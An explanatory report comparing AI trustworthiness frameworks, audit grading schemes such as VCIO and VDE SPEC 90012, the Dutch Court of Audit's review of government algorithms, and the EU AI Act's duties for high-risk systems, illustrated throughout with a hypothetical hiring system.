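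Germany's MISSION KI standard draws on the Fraunhofer catalogue and on a grading scheme from VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. The OECD's *MISSION KI* entry, in its online catalogue of AI tools, describes the November 2025 version. The assessor first decides how much protection the people or interests at stake need on each criterion, and then grades the system from A to D. Where the need is high, the system must get an A. A pass applies to one version of the system and lapses if its purpose changes. By February 2026, VDE was offering to help companies with such evaluations, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026). The standard is voluntary and covers only systems below the high-risk threshold of the EU AI Act. The hiring system is above that threshold, so its provider could not use a MISSION KI pass to show that it is fit for sale.

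In the United States, many organisations use NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the federal standards institute. Its four functions are govern, map, measure and manage. Under these, an organisation assigns responsibility for risks, works out where they arise, measures them and acts on them. Version 1.0 is under revision. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. If NIST does so, the revised version will contain fewer social criteria, so anyone comparing frameworks has to state which version they coded.

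ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage their AI. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) lists some of its requirements: organisations must document how they trained, evaluated and refined a model, and staff must be able to report concerns confidentially and anonymously. The standard also covers assessments of a system's impact, and its companion ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying them out.

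IEEE CertifAIEd, a certification programme run by an international engineers' association, has criteria for accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. UNESCO's 2023 ethical impact assessment is a questionnaire based on its 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and intended largely for public bodies that buy AI systems.

| Framework | Social criteria | Ethical criteria | Legal criteria | What it mainly checks |
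|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTAI (2020) | Energy, work and skills, accessibility, democracy | Human agency, fairness, explanations | Data protection; a prior assessment of fundamental rights | Processes, by self-assessment |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | No separate dimension | Fairness, autonomy and control, transparency | Data protection | Documents, including measured results against targets |
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 (2023, under revision) | Harm to communities, society and the environment, treated as risks | Fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability | Privacy, without binding duties | Processes for managing risk |
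| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Effects on culture, values and norms | Needs of those affected, channels for raising concerns | Legal, regulatory and contractual obligations | Processes and documents |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Effects on individuals, groups and society | Expected benefits and harms | Legal duties as context for the assessment | The process of assessing impact and its documentation |
| IEEE CertifAIEd | No separate set | Accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias | Privacy, treated as an ethical matter | Documents and other evidence given to an assessor |
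| MISSION KI (2025) | Accessibility, participation of those concerned | Non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight | Protection of personal and proprietary data | Documents and technical tests |
| UNESCO ethical impact assessment (2023) | Effects on communities and the environment | Fairness, oversight, transparency, accountability | Human rights, privacy | Processes and expected effects, by questionnaire |

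Sorting criteria into these columns takes judgement. Another reader could move accessibility to the legal column, because many countries require it by law. The term "reliability" can also be misread. In the NIST and MISSION KI documents, it describes a system that performs dependably, not a property of a measurement.

Most of the frameworks focus on what an organisation does. Fraunhofer and MISSION KI come closer to the system's behaviour because they call for measured targets or technical tests, but neither sets one acceptable gap between women and men for all hiring systems. ALTAI asks whether the organisation ensured "a quantitative analysis or metrics" for its definition of fairness. A provider could truthfully answer yes after calculating that qualified men reach the top twenty twice as often as qualified women, even if it then did nothing about it.

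### Social criteria: where there are thresholds and where there are only questions

ALTAI covers energy, accessibility, jobs and democracy. Energy is the easiest of these to measure, because electricity use can be metered. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks whether the system could harm the environment, whether the organisation set up ways of evaluating this "where possible", and whether it defined measures to reduce the harm. It suggests evaluating energy use and carbon emissions. If a provider reports that ranking 1,000 CVs takes two kilowatt-hours, the auditor can check that figure but cannot say whether the system passes, because ALTAI sets no limit. The criteria of MISSION KI do not include energy.

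Accessibility comes closest to having a threshold. ALTAI includes questions on whether people who use screen readers can operate the interface and whether the developers consulted people who need assistive technology. It also refers to published standards for accessible design, which contain tests that an auditor can use. Under MISSION KI, a provider must reach a minimum grade for accessibility if the need for protection is high. But the provider's interface may be only the screen that the recruiter sees. If the employer bought its application form from another company, a blind applicant can be unable to apply even though the ranking software meets every accessibility criterion.

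The expert group asks whether the system affects work, whether it could leave people less skilled, whether the organisation offered training, and whether it informed and consulted the affected workers and their representatives "in advance". It sets no limit on job losses, so an employer that replaced five of its six recruiters could answer all of these questions satisfactorily. The consultation question has no numerical threshold either, but an employer can still fail it, because an auditor can compare the minutes of the consultation with the date the employer signed the contract.

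The questions on democracy are the vaguest. An organisation must state whether its system could have a negative impact on society or democracy, and whether it took measures to prevent this. The expert group gives examples, such as amplifying fake news and segregating the electorate, but no indicator, period or point of comparison. For the hiring system, most providers would presumably answer "no", and the auditor would have little basis for disagreeing, even in a town where all the large employers use the same ranking.

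Audits can easily overlook data labellers, the people who sort and tag the examples from which a model learns. McCormack and Bendechache report concern in the literature about AI systems that depend on underpaid workers, and include fair labour among the matters to evaluate. But ALTAI's questions on work concern the workplace where an organisation introduces a system. The expert group wants the environmental assessment to cover a system's "entire supply chain" but makes no similar request about labour. MISSION KI has no criterion for labellers' conditions either. Setting a threshold would be fairly easy, since an auditor could compare labellers' hourly pay with a local living wage, but getting the payroll records from a subcontractor abroad would be much harder.

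Asking whether an organisation has considered a problem can prompt it to do so. A small company may never have considered whether a blind person can use its product, and asking takes little effort. The expert group says that it wants to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and a fixed limit might even hinder that if people stopped thinking once they had met it. For an audit, however, the answers are weak evidence. ALTAI's question on participation is whether the organisation considered a mechanism for including the widest range of stakeholders, so a provider that briefly discussed the idea and rejected it can answer yes.

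### One word, seven sets of requirements

Transparency appears in almost every framework, so it is a good test of how similar the requirements are when frameworks use the same word. Genovesi and colleagues compared seven documents: the EU's 2019 guidelines, the AI Act, the Fraunhofer guideline, the VDE specification, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and the standards ISO 22989 and IEEE 7000. The table gives some of their results, with an example from the hiring system.

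| Possible requirement | Documents that clearly include it | What it could mean for the hiring system |
|---|---|---|
| Explain a particular output | All except IEEE 7000 | A reason why this applicant came twenty-first |
| Tell users that the system uses AI | All except ISO 22989 and IEEE 7000 | A notice on the recruiter's screen |
| Provide for affected people who are not users | All except ISO 22989 | Information written for applicants |
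| Provide for testing and auditing bodies | Four of the seven | Test records that an auditor can read |
| Provide for regulators | The AI Act and the VDE specification | A file for the public authority |
| Be transparent when retiring the system | ISO 22989 | A record that the provider deleted the CVs |

All seven documents relate transparency to code, models and training data, and all hold that different audiences need different information. Nevertheless, Genovesi and colleagues found that no two had fully compatible ideas of transparency. In the OECD scheme, the VDE specification and the Fraunhofer guideline, the definition was unclear or missing, so readers have to infer it from the proposed measures.

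The differences could determine whether an applicant learns why she was rejected. One provider could publish technical documentation, describe its training data, and call its system transparent, but send her only a one-line rejection. Another could give her a clear reason but refuse to let an auditor see the model. Both systems are transparent in some sense, and readers of an audit report could not tell them apart unless it specified who must receive which information.

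Some of the gaps reflect a document's purpose, scope or date. ISO 22989 defines terms, so it contains few duties towards applicants. IEEE 7000 covers the design of all kinds of systems, not only AI. The AI Act is the newest of the seven and the only one to deal explicitly with a company that builds its product on another company's general-purpose model. The others mostly assume a single manufacturer. The comparison supports the claim that the word has no settled meaning, but ranking the documents by how many of the 24 features they contain would be a mistake.

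### What researchers define and measure

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics. They searched the proceedings from 2018 to 2025 for the word "trustworthiness" and, after removing six extended abstracts, screened 235 papers. They kept 43 that contributed to understanding the trustworthiness of a system, and excluded reviews and papers that only called for trustworthiness.

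Three of the researchers independently coded a quarter of the papers, with an average kappa of 0.62. They then spent about two months discussing their differences and recoding, and reached 0.91. The first figure is a better measure of how clear the categories were, because the three had come to share an interpretation by the time they reached the second. A newcomer with the same instructions might not reach the same interpretation.

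Mehrotra and colleagues found seven themes in how 43 papers define trustworthiness. Some papers base it on transparency, and others on dependable performance, even if nobody can see how the system works. Others emphasise audits and compliance, ethics, effects on society, or people's tendency to treat software as human. The rest borrow existing definitions, including Mayer and colleagues' model of ability, benevolence and integrity. Mehrotra and colleagues also compared the papers with an ISO list of the components of trustworthiness and found transparency in 21 papers, accountability and explainability in 12 each, and safety in only 3.

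The measurements were just as varied. Some researchers asked people to rate a system on a scale, and some recorded how often people accepted its answers. Others calculated error rates, held interviews or examined documentation. The reviewers object that many papers confuse trust with trustworthiness. For example, recruiters might accept nearly every ranking from a biased system that looked professional, and a study that measured trustworthiness by how often they agreed would give that system a high score.

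In 34 of the 43 papers, the reviewers found no explicit attempt to verify or validate trustworthiness, though their discussion says "nearly half", which does not match their own count. Surveys were the most common method in the other nine, and the reviewers note that these nine took place in controlled settings. They also found little on environmental impact, social justice or who gets to decide what counts as trustworthy. The search limits all these figures, because a paper that tested a hiring algorithm for bias but never used the word "trustworthiness" would not be among the 235. The review therefore describes how researchers use the concept of trustworthiness, and probably understates how much they know about particular criteria.

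McCormack and Bendechache started from the criteria instead. They selected publications from 971 Google Scholar results, followed citations to find more papers and standards, and sorted the resulting 63 publications under the seven EU requirements. Fairness had by far the most developed metrics. Many compare groups, such as women and men, and others test whether an individual's result would change if a protected characteristic were different. Proposed levels of acceptable fairness are rare, but one metric for loan decisions included them.

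Privacy and robustness also had some technical metrics. In differential privacy, for example, a developer adds randomness so that the output reveals less about any one person, and a number called epsilon (ε) expresses how much it can reveal. A lower ε means more randomness and more privacy, but usually lowers accuracy. For transparency, human oversight and accountability, the survey found mostly questionnaires and documentation checklists. Several studies judged explanations by asking users how much they trusted the system, which is the same confusion that Mehrotra and colleagues criticise.

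McCormack and Bendechache found no metrics for societal and environmental well-being, but their search may have missed some. It required at least one of the words bias, fairness, trust, explainability, ethics, governance or transparency, and included no term for energy, emissions or employment. Engineers can measure the electricity that a model consumes, and a paper on that subject might contain none of the required words. Still, there seems to be no agreed way to use such figures to judge trustworthiness, and it remains an open question what unit to use for measuring effects on democracy.

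### Tools, certification marks and the limits of counting

The OECD's online catalogue lists tools that help providers act on these criteria. Papademas and colleagues analysed the catalogue as it stood on 17 July 2025, when it contained 938 tools, including software, checklists and training courses. Educational tools were the rarest type. Twenty-four of the tools were trust or quality marks, which providers can show to customers. Transparency was the most common aim, followed by fairness and robustness. Few tools dealt with explainability or digital security, and very few with environmental sustainability.

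The marks mostly apply once a model exists, when developers test it or an organisation runs it. Few cover planning or data collection, when labellers do their work and a provider chooses whose CVs the model will learn from. Papademas and colleagues argue that faults found so late can be too expensive to fix. They also found that the marks mainly address data scientists, developers and business leaders, and seldom policymakers, and conclude from this that companies largely use marks to police themselves.

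The imbalance is probably real, since it matches what McCormack and Bendechache found in the research literature. But Papademas and colleagues used the OECD's labels without recoding the tools, so the exact pattern depends on how those labels were assigned. For example, the catalogue labels transparency and explainability separately, while most of the documents that Genovesi and colleagues studied treat explanations as part of transparency. A different labelling rule could make the shortage of explainability tools look smaller. The conclusion about self-policing also goes a little beyond the data, because the list of intended users does not show who does the checking. A mark aimed at developers can still involve an independent assessor.

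A catalogue also does not show whether anyone uses the tools it lists. The OECD does not vet the tools in its catalogue, and its entry for MISSION KI listed no use cases. Comparisons based only on reading the frameworks have the same limit. Researchers can establish from the text that ALTAI includes a question about consulting workers, but they need to study employers to find out whether that consultation happens.

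A criterion that everyone applies may still be invalid. Two providers of hiring systems may both report that they tested for fairness, when one only checked that applicants' names were excluded from the model's input and the other compared selection rates across groups and changed the model. Someone coding their questionnaires would record the same answer for both, so an auditor has to read the evidence behind the answer to tell them apart.

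## Document review: how answers to a questionnaire become a grade

In a document review, the auditor judges an organisation by its contracts, test reports, training records and other files. If two providers of hiring systems both report that they tested for fairness, she needs a rule for deciding whose files get the better grade. The VCIO model is one public set of such rules, named after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. The AI Ethics Impact Group published it in *From Principles to Practice* in 2020. The engineering association VDE and the foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung led the group, which included computer scientists, philosophers and engineers. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) turned the model into VDE SPEC 90012, a specification with 53 questions and a method for calculating grades.

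### From a value to an answer

In the model, each value, such as fairness, has several criteria, and each criterion has one or more indicators, which are questions. Each question has up to seven possible answers, called observables. These are descriptions lettered from A (best) to G (worst). The auditor compares the provider's files with the descriptions and picks the one that fits. She need not observe the system itself, so the name "observable" is a little misleading.

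The AI Ethics Impact Group insists that nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. In its example, people who drink from a lake want little phosphate in the water, while people who fish in it want more, because the fish depend on it. Both value water quality and can use the phosphate level as an indicator, but they disagree about which level is good. The group concludes that each step down from a value requires a new value judgement, which people have to negotiate, using scientific and technical advice.

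Even the choice of letters involves such judgements. One question in the 2022 specification is whether the provider has metrics for fairness. A provider with several metrics that fit its definition of fairness gets a C. If it developed them with the affected groups, it gets a B, and if it also publishes them, it gets an A. The idea of fairness does not imply that consultation and publication are worth one grade each, so the project group had to decide this. Its members came mainly from universities and from companies such as BASF, Siemens and SAP, and its list of members includes no trade union or organisation of affected people.

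### Twelve questions about fairness

The specification divides fairness into three criteria. The first, fairness during development, has seven questions, such as whether the provider identified marginalised groups, adopted a definition of fairness and analysed its data for bias. The second, working conditions and the supply chain, has two. The third, ecology, has three, on renewable electricity, the energy used in training and electronic waste. The table paraphrases the answers to two of these twelve questions.

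| Grade | Did the provider evaluate the working conditions of outside data labellers? | How much of the electricity in the data centres used for development is renewable? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes: safety, social security and protection from exploitation, and strains specific to labelling, such as disturbing material | At least 99%, and the data centres are climate positive |
| B | Yes, except for the strains specific to labelling | At least 99% |
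| C | Only safety, or only social security and exploitation | At least 80% |
| D | No, but it documents the labelling and discloses that outsiders did it | At least 60% |
| E | No, but it discloses that outsiders did the labelling | At least 40% |
| F | (no answer at this level) | At least 20% |
| G | No evaluation or documentation | Less than 20% |

The electricity question is close to a measurement, so two auditors with the same bills should choose the same letter. But it covers only the data centres used for development, so a provider could get an A even if the servers that rank CVs every day run on coal power.

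The labelling question covers the working conditions of data labellers, which ALTAI and the MISSION KI standard leave out. The AI Ethics Impact Group had pointed out that labelling companies, especially in Asia, often deny their workers a minimum wage and other rights. But the grade depends on whether the provider evaluated the conditions, not on what it found, so a provider whose evaluation recorded illegal pay could still get an A.

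As in ALTAI, none of the seven questions about development sets a limit on the gap between groups. A provider that consulted the affected groups and published its metrics could therefore get an A on these questions, however large a gap the metrics showed.

### How the letters add up

Each letter grade has a penalty score, from 0 for A to 6 for G. To grade a criterion, the assessor averages its indicators' scores, rounds the result to a whole number and converts it back into a letter. She leaves out questions that do not apply, such as the one on outside labellers if the provider used none.

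Two kinds of indicator can override the average. A negative anchor is a necessary condition, so a G on it gives the whole criterion a G. A positive anchor is a sufficient condition, so an A on it gives the whole criterion an A. For example, a provider that can justify its claim that a dataset contains no personal data gets an A for protecting personal data, whatever its other answers are. None of the twelve fairness questions is an anchor.

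The assessor then averages the criteria, all with equal weight, to grade the value. There are no anchors at this stage. Suppose the provider of the hiring system gets an A for development, a G for working conditions and an A for ecology:

(0 + 6 + 0) / 3 = 2, which is a C.

The provider gets a C for fairness even though it did nothing to check how its suppliers treat their workers. The next table compares this grade with the one it would get if the worst criterion determined the grade.

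| Development | Working conditions | Ecology | Fairness, by averaging | Fairness, by lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | G | A | C | G |
| G | A | A | C | G |
| A | C | E | C | E |
| C | C | C | C | C |

The provider in the second row has no definition of fairness, no metrics and no analysis of its data for bias. It still gets a C because it uses clean electricity and monitors its suppliers. In the 2020 version, environmental sustainability was a separate value with its own grade, so it could not make up for discrimination. Hauschke and Hildebrandt moved it under fairness, so a good environmental record can now offset discrimination in the grade.

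Weighting the criteria equally also gives the questions unequal weights, because some criteria have more questions than others. Before rounding, each of the three ecology questions accounts for a ninth of the fairness grade, and each of the seven development questions accounts for a twenty-first. The question about how a provider disposes of old computers therefore counts more than twice as much as the question about whether it looked for bias in its data.

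One of the three privacy criteria consists of a single question, whether the organisation complies with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the only answers are yes (A) and no (G). Because the three grades are averaged, a provider that breaks this law but gets an A on the other two criteria gets a C for privacy.

The rounding rule is also ambiguous. Assessors must round to the "next integer", and the only worked example rounds 0.5 to 1, which is consistent with both rounding to the nearest integer and always rounding up. Three criteria graded A, G and B average 2.33, so one assessor could round down to a C and another up to a D from the same answers.

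### Averages, minimum requirements and the case for a simple label

The AI Ethics Impact Group advised against averaging. In school, a good mark in one test makes up for a bad mark in another, but in water quality ratings, too much phosphate lowers the rating whatever the salt level. The group thought AI ratings should work like water quality ratings, because the indicators for AI are necessary conditions and cannot replace one another. If a provider checks for bias but does nothing about the bias it finds, the effect is the same as if it had never checked. The 2022 specification uses averages, even though Hauschke had belonged to the 2020 group.

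Another objection to averaging is that it treats the step from A to B as equal to the step from F to G, although the letters only give an order. Suppose one provider gets A, G and A, and another gets D, D and D. Under the official scores, where lower is better, they average 2 and 3, so the first provider is better. If a G were worth 12 points instead of 6, the first would average 4 and the second would be better. Both scales put the letters in the same order, so the order alone doesn't determine which provider should rank higher.

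The lowest-grade rule avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the grades. But it still assumes that a D for labour is comparable to a D for electricity, and it gives a provider with one bad criterion the same grade as a provider with three. The AI Ethics Impact Group noted that minimum requirements give a provider little reason to improve anything above the minimum, and suggested adding a plus sign to a grade for extra achievements. Minimum requirements can be more selective than a plain lowest-grade rule. For instance, a C for fairness could require at least a C for bias analysis but accept an E for electronic waste.

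The specification already uses the lowest grade when a system contains several datasets or models that deserve different answers to the same question. A provider therefore cannot make up for an undocumented dataset with a well-documented one, though it can still make up for neglecting workers by using solar power.

The argument for a label is that few people will read 53 answers. The AI Ethics Impact Group modelled its label on the EU's energy label, with a letter grade for each value. A purchasing department could use it to filter products, and a regulator could demand a minimum grade. The group wanted to grade a system independently of its use, then require better grades for uses where the possible harm is greater and people have less chance to avoid or challenge the decision. For example, a hiring system should need good grades because job applicants cannot choose which software ranks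 them.

A label like this is useful only if it still shows serious failures. A regulator that required at least a C for fairness would admit every provider in the table above, including the one that never looked for bias. If the label showed the lowest grade, or set minimum requirements for the most serious questions, it would be just as easy to read and much harder to misuse.

Labels from different schemes are not comparable either. *Ethical AI Governance* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) reviewed 34 papers on evaluation methods and found inconsistent criteria and metrics even where the methods and industries were similar. It also reports that questionnaires usually take a long time to complete, and that companies may not know enough about external data to answer them. For example, a provider that bought its CVs from a data broker might not know who labelled them.

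### The VPCIO revision: principles and context

In *Implementing AI ethics* (2025), Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand added a level of principles between values and criteria, turning VCIO into VPCIO. They understand a value as a desirable state and a principle as a guide to action. Justice, for example, is a value, and non-discrimination is one of the principles for achieving it. They recognise three values (well-being, justice and understanding) and treat transparency, accountability, privacy and reliability as principles. The new level brings the model closer to published ethics guidelines, most of which consist of principles. It matters less to an auditor, who must still grade answers to many of the same questions.

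Their changes to the grading matter more. Under the 2022 rules, a provider fails a negative anchor only with a G, but Martin and colleagues argue that a D can be unacceptable when lives are at stake. Their main example is a robot that emergency services would send into an area with a suspected radioactive source. They suppose that the robot needs at least a C for its security measures but gets a D because its developer has only partly defined them. Since that grade is below the minimum, the criterion also gets a D. The robot still gets a B for well-being if ordinary averaging resumes above the criterion, but a D if the failure carries up through every level.

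Martin and colleagues think the choice between these two results depends on context. They imagine that the robot detects people of colour only 50% of the time and other people 95% of the time. Since someone could die, they let this failure determine the grade for the value of justice. They also imagine a face-swapping program that works less well when swapping faces between a person of colour and a white person. If people use it only for private entertainment, one could reasonably let the failure count only towards the average, as long as users can see the low grade for non-discrimination. The robot comes from a real research project, but both faults are hypothetical. The examples illustrate how the rules work but don't establish whether different assessors would apply them in the same way.

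The revision handles offsetting well, but somebody has to choose the anchors and minimum grades. Martin and colleagues assume that a separate body will do this. If the provider of the hiring system chose them, it could pick the questions on which it already did well. Grades would also be harder to compare, because a C for one product might be based on different rules from a C for another.

The questionnaire also doesn't cover the detection rates in the robot example. Martin and colleagues took their questions about non-discrimination from the 2022 specification, where the seven questions on development concern definitions, metrics and documentation. A developer could answer all seven well and still build a robot that fails to detect half the people of colour, which someone would discover only by testing the robot.

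### Dashboards without a total

An auditor can also report each result separately and leave out the total. *A Multidimensional Approach to Ethical AI Auditing* (Teixeira, Cortés and colleagues, 2025) describes a dashboard that does this and was tried on two datasets, including 1,000 German credit applications. Part of the dashboard shows answers to a 36-question version of ALTAI. A strong yes scores 2, a weak yes 1 and a no 0. A radar chart shows the score for each category, adjusted for the number of questions. A company can also display its earlier answers on the chart to see whether it has improved.

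In this questionnaire, "not applicable" scores 0, the same as "no", whereas the VDE specification lets the assessor leave out a question that doesn't apply. A company could therefore look weak on the chart because some questions don't apply to it.

The test results for the credit data show the advantage of reporting separate figures. Teixeira and colleagues measured how well several models told good credit risks from bad ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and 50 is no better than guessing. They then made small changes to the data to mislead the models, and measured robustness by dividing the new score by the old one. A simple decision tree had the highest robustness score, at 77%, and a support vector machine, a more complex model, had the lowest, at 55%. But the decision tree had fallen from 66 to 51, and the support vector machine from 96 to 53. Both were little better than guessing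 on the altered data, and the tree scored higher for robustness because its original score was lower. A reader who saw only the robustness scores would probably choose the wrong model.

A dashboard can still allow offsetting, because each figure on it may combine several measures. Teixeira and colleagues combine five fairness metrics into one "bias measure" with fixed weights. When they applied one correction for age bias, the gap in approval rates between younger and older applicants shrank from 12.4 to 0.4 percentage points, while the gap in error rates grew from 27.4 to 29.5. The bias measure fell from 7.3% to 3.7%, but whether this is an improvement depends on which gap matters more. Teixeira and colleagues warn that metrics can give partly incompatible results and that providers should not rely on them passively.

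An employer choosing a hiring system still has to decide how to weigh the figures on the dashboard. If it does this privately, applicants cannot see how much discrimination it accepted in return for accuracy. Applicants can at least object to a published formula, even a poor one.

### Nine Dutch government algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has used document-based criteria to examine systems that affect millions of people. Its report *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covers one algorithm from each of nine public bodies. Some were simple, such as a program that sends traffic fines to the right address. Others partly automated decisions, such as those on housing benefit and fitness to drive.

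The criteria came from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* (2021) and fall under five headings: governance and accountability, model and data, privacy, general IT controls, and ethics. According to the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, the Court drew on experts and existing rules to compile a list of questions that auditors can filter. The headline result was whether an algorithm met all the basic requirements, not an average score.

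The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists the three that met the requirements as the systems for assessing drivers' medical fitness, matching fines to number plates and checking benefit payments. Six of the nine organisations did not know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity data office could not independently verify that its software judged passport photographs correctly, and the police did not check for bias in a system that predicts where and when crime is likely. The auditors deliberately chose high-impact, high-risk algorithms, so these results do not show how common such faults are across the Dutch government.

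Some of these findings are as firm as any an audit can produce. If an organisation has no record of who can open its data, the missing record is itself the fault. A contract that leaves responsibilities undefined is also a fault in itself, and an employer could have such a contract with the provider of its hiring system.

The finding about the police is different, because a missing check for bias does not show that the system is biased. The responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, that the Court could not tell whether the selection criteria had been discriminatory without looking deeper into the algorithm. *Algoritmes getoetst*, the Dutch text of the Algemene Rekenkamer's report, likewise concludes only that organisations that do not look for such errors cannot be sure that their algorithms give everyone the same outcomes.

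The government also disputed one of the criteria. According to a further answer to the Tweede Kamer (2022), the police failed on data protection because the Court had tested them against the GDPR, while a separate law on police data applied to the system. The police had concluded that this law did not require an impact assessment. If they were right, the mark measured compliance with the wrong law. The dispute does not affect the finding that the police had no check for bias.

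The interior ministry's State Secretary for Digitisation promised to deal with the shortcomings, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying. After the report, the minister responsible for the police asked them to record their checks for bias more rigorously, and the police set up a working group on the recommendations. The Court also warned that switching an algorithm off has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one that assessed applications for personal care budgets, officials had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

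Two years later, 70 government organisations told the Netherlands Court of Audit that they were using or had used 433 AI systems (*Focus on AI in central government*, 2024). The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public register of algorithms. The Court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their systems as low risk. These findings suggest that documentation was still poor across the government, though the survey was too broad to show whether the six organisations from 2022 had corrected their faults.

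Even better documentation would not fully show how a system behaves. The provider of the hiring system could have a definition of fairness, a set of metrics, a signed contract and a complete access list, all accurate on the day the auditor reads them. The provider might then retrain the model, or the employer might use it to hire nurses instead of warehouse managers. Even if nothing changes, the files contain only the results of tests that somebody chose to run and record. If nobody tested how the system treats a five-year break in a CV, the auditor will have to submit such a CV herself to find out.

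## Legal analysis: how duties in law become audit tests

The Dutch police disputed their failing mark on data protection in an argument over which law applied to their system. An auditor must answer that question before testing for compliance, and the applicable law seldom specifies what to look for. For instance, the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system, but it contains no test for effective oversight.

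To turn a legal duty into a test, the auditor interprets the rule, names the interest it protects, chooses evidence, and looks for a threshold. If the law sets no threshold, the auditor makes a judgement and gives reasons for it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, avoid over-relying on them, and override them. Its stated purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. For a system that ranks applicants, this purpose supports reading the article as protecting an applicant's interest in having someone notice a wrongful rejection. A button that moves an applicant up the list could satisfy a narrower reading, but it does not protect applicants if reviewers have no time to use it.

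The auditor would then check how many minutes the recruiter has for each CV, whether a manager lets her depart from the ranking, and how often she does. If the logs show that recruiters changed none of 4,000 rankings, the system may have made no mistakes, or the recruiters may not have been looking for them. The auditor would have to read some of the rejected CVs to find out. The Act sets no minimum number of corrections, and a minimum would probably do little good, since recruiters could meet it by swapping names at random.

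Other duties need much less interpretation. An employer must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, so the auditor can ask for one from five months ago.

### The duties on high-risk systems

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. An exception covers systems that only do narrow preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, so a provider could hardly use it for software that scores applicants. *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the draft guidelines that the European Commission has released on these classifications. The table shows how an auditor might apply the main duties to the hiring system.

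| Duty | Evidence for the hiring system | Threshold in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | A list of foreseeable harms to applicants, test results, reasons for accepting the remaining risk | The provider sets metrics and thresholds before testing |
| Data (Article 10) | Where the CVs came from, whose are missing, what the provider did about bias | "Sufficiently representative", with no figure |
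| Documentation and logs (Articles 11 and 12) | A technical file, automatic records of the system's operation | A minimum list of contents; logs kept for at least six months |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Recruiters' training, time and authority; changes to the ranking | None |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | The accuracy declared in the instructions, tests that support it | An "appropriate level", with no figure |

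The risk management duty requires the provider to define its thresholds before it tests. An auditor can therefore compare the dates on the threshold and test files and catch a provider that ran the test first and then chose a threshold it had already met. But the provider can still choose a lax threshold. If it decided in advance to accept a system that selects women at half the rate of men, it would have followed the procedure, and the auditor would have to argue that the threshold was not appropriate to the system's purpose.

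"Sufficiently representative" can be interpreted in several ways, and more data cannot settle which is right. The training CVs could represent the people who applied in the past, the people qualified for the job, or everyone of working age in the region. If few women applied because the employer had a bad reputation among women, even a perfect sample of past applicants would contain few women. The interest in equal treatment is a reason to compare the data with the people who could do the job, but the Act does not explicitly require that comparison. The accuracy duty also leaves room for interpretation, since a system can predict past hiring decisions very accurately without measuring ability.

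### Who checks before the system goes on sale

A provider must complete a conformity assessment before it sells a high-risk system. For hiring systems, the provider does this itself. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical file, and checks that it designed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration, applies the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. Of the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need assessment by an independent notified body.

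An independent assessor, which the Act calls a notified body, would see much more of a system than a customer does. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022), an analysis of the Act's 2021 draft for researchers in human-computer interaction, says a notified body could demand full access to the training and test data, further tests and, if it gave reasons, the source code. A CE mark on the hiring system does not show an employer that anyone outside the company that built it has looked at any of these.

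Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. An auditor cannot do the work if it sold the platform related non-audit services in the previous twelve months, if it would be auditing the platform for more than ten years in a row, or if its fee depends on the result. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. A platform that does not get a fully positive report must respond to the recommendations within a month. LinkedIn is one of the platforms covered, so its yearly outside audit includes its job recommendations, while a provider that ranks applicants for thousands of employers can assess itself.

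The platform auditor still has to interpret the law. The duties she checks include assessing and reducing "systemic risks", for example to fundamental rights and elections, but the law gives no figure for how much reduction is enough. Independence makes her less likely to favour the platform but does not help her decide where to set the threshold.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

None of the duties in the table binds the provider of the hiring system yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

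Other parts of the Act do apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including using AI to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Since August 2026, providers of chatbots that interview applicants have had to make sure the applicants know they are talking to a machine. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to hiring software, and for now an auditor in the EU would mostly test the hiring system against those laws.

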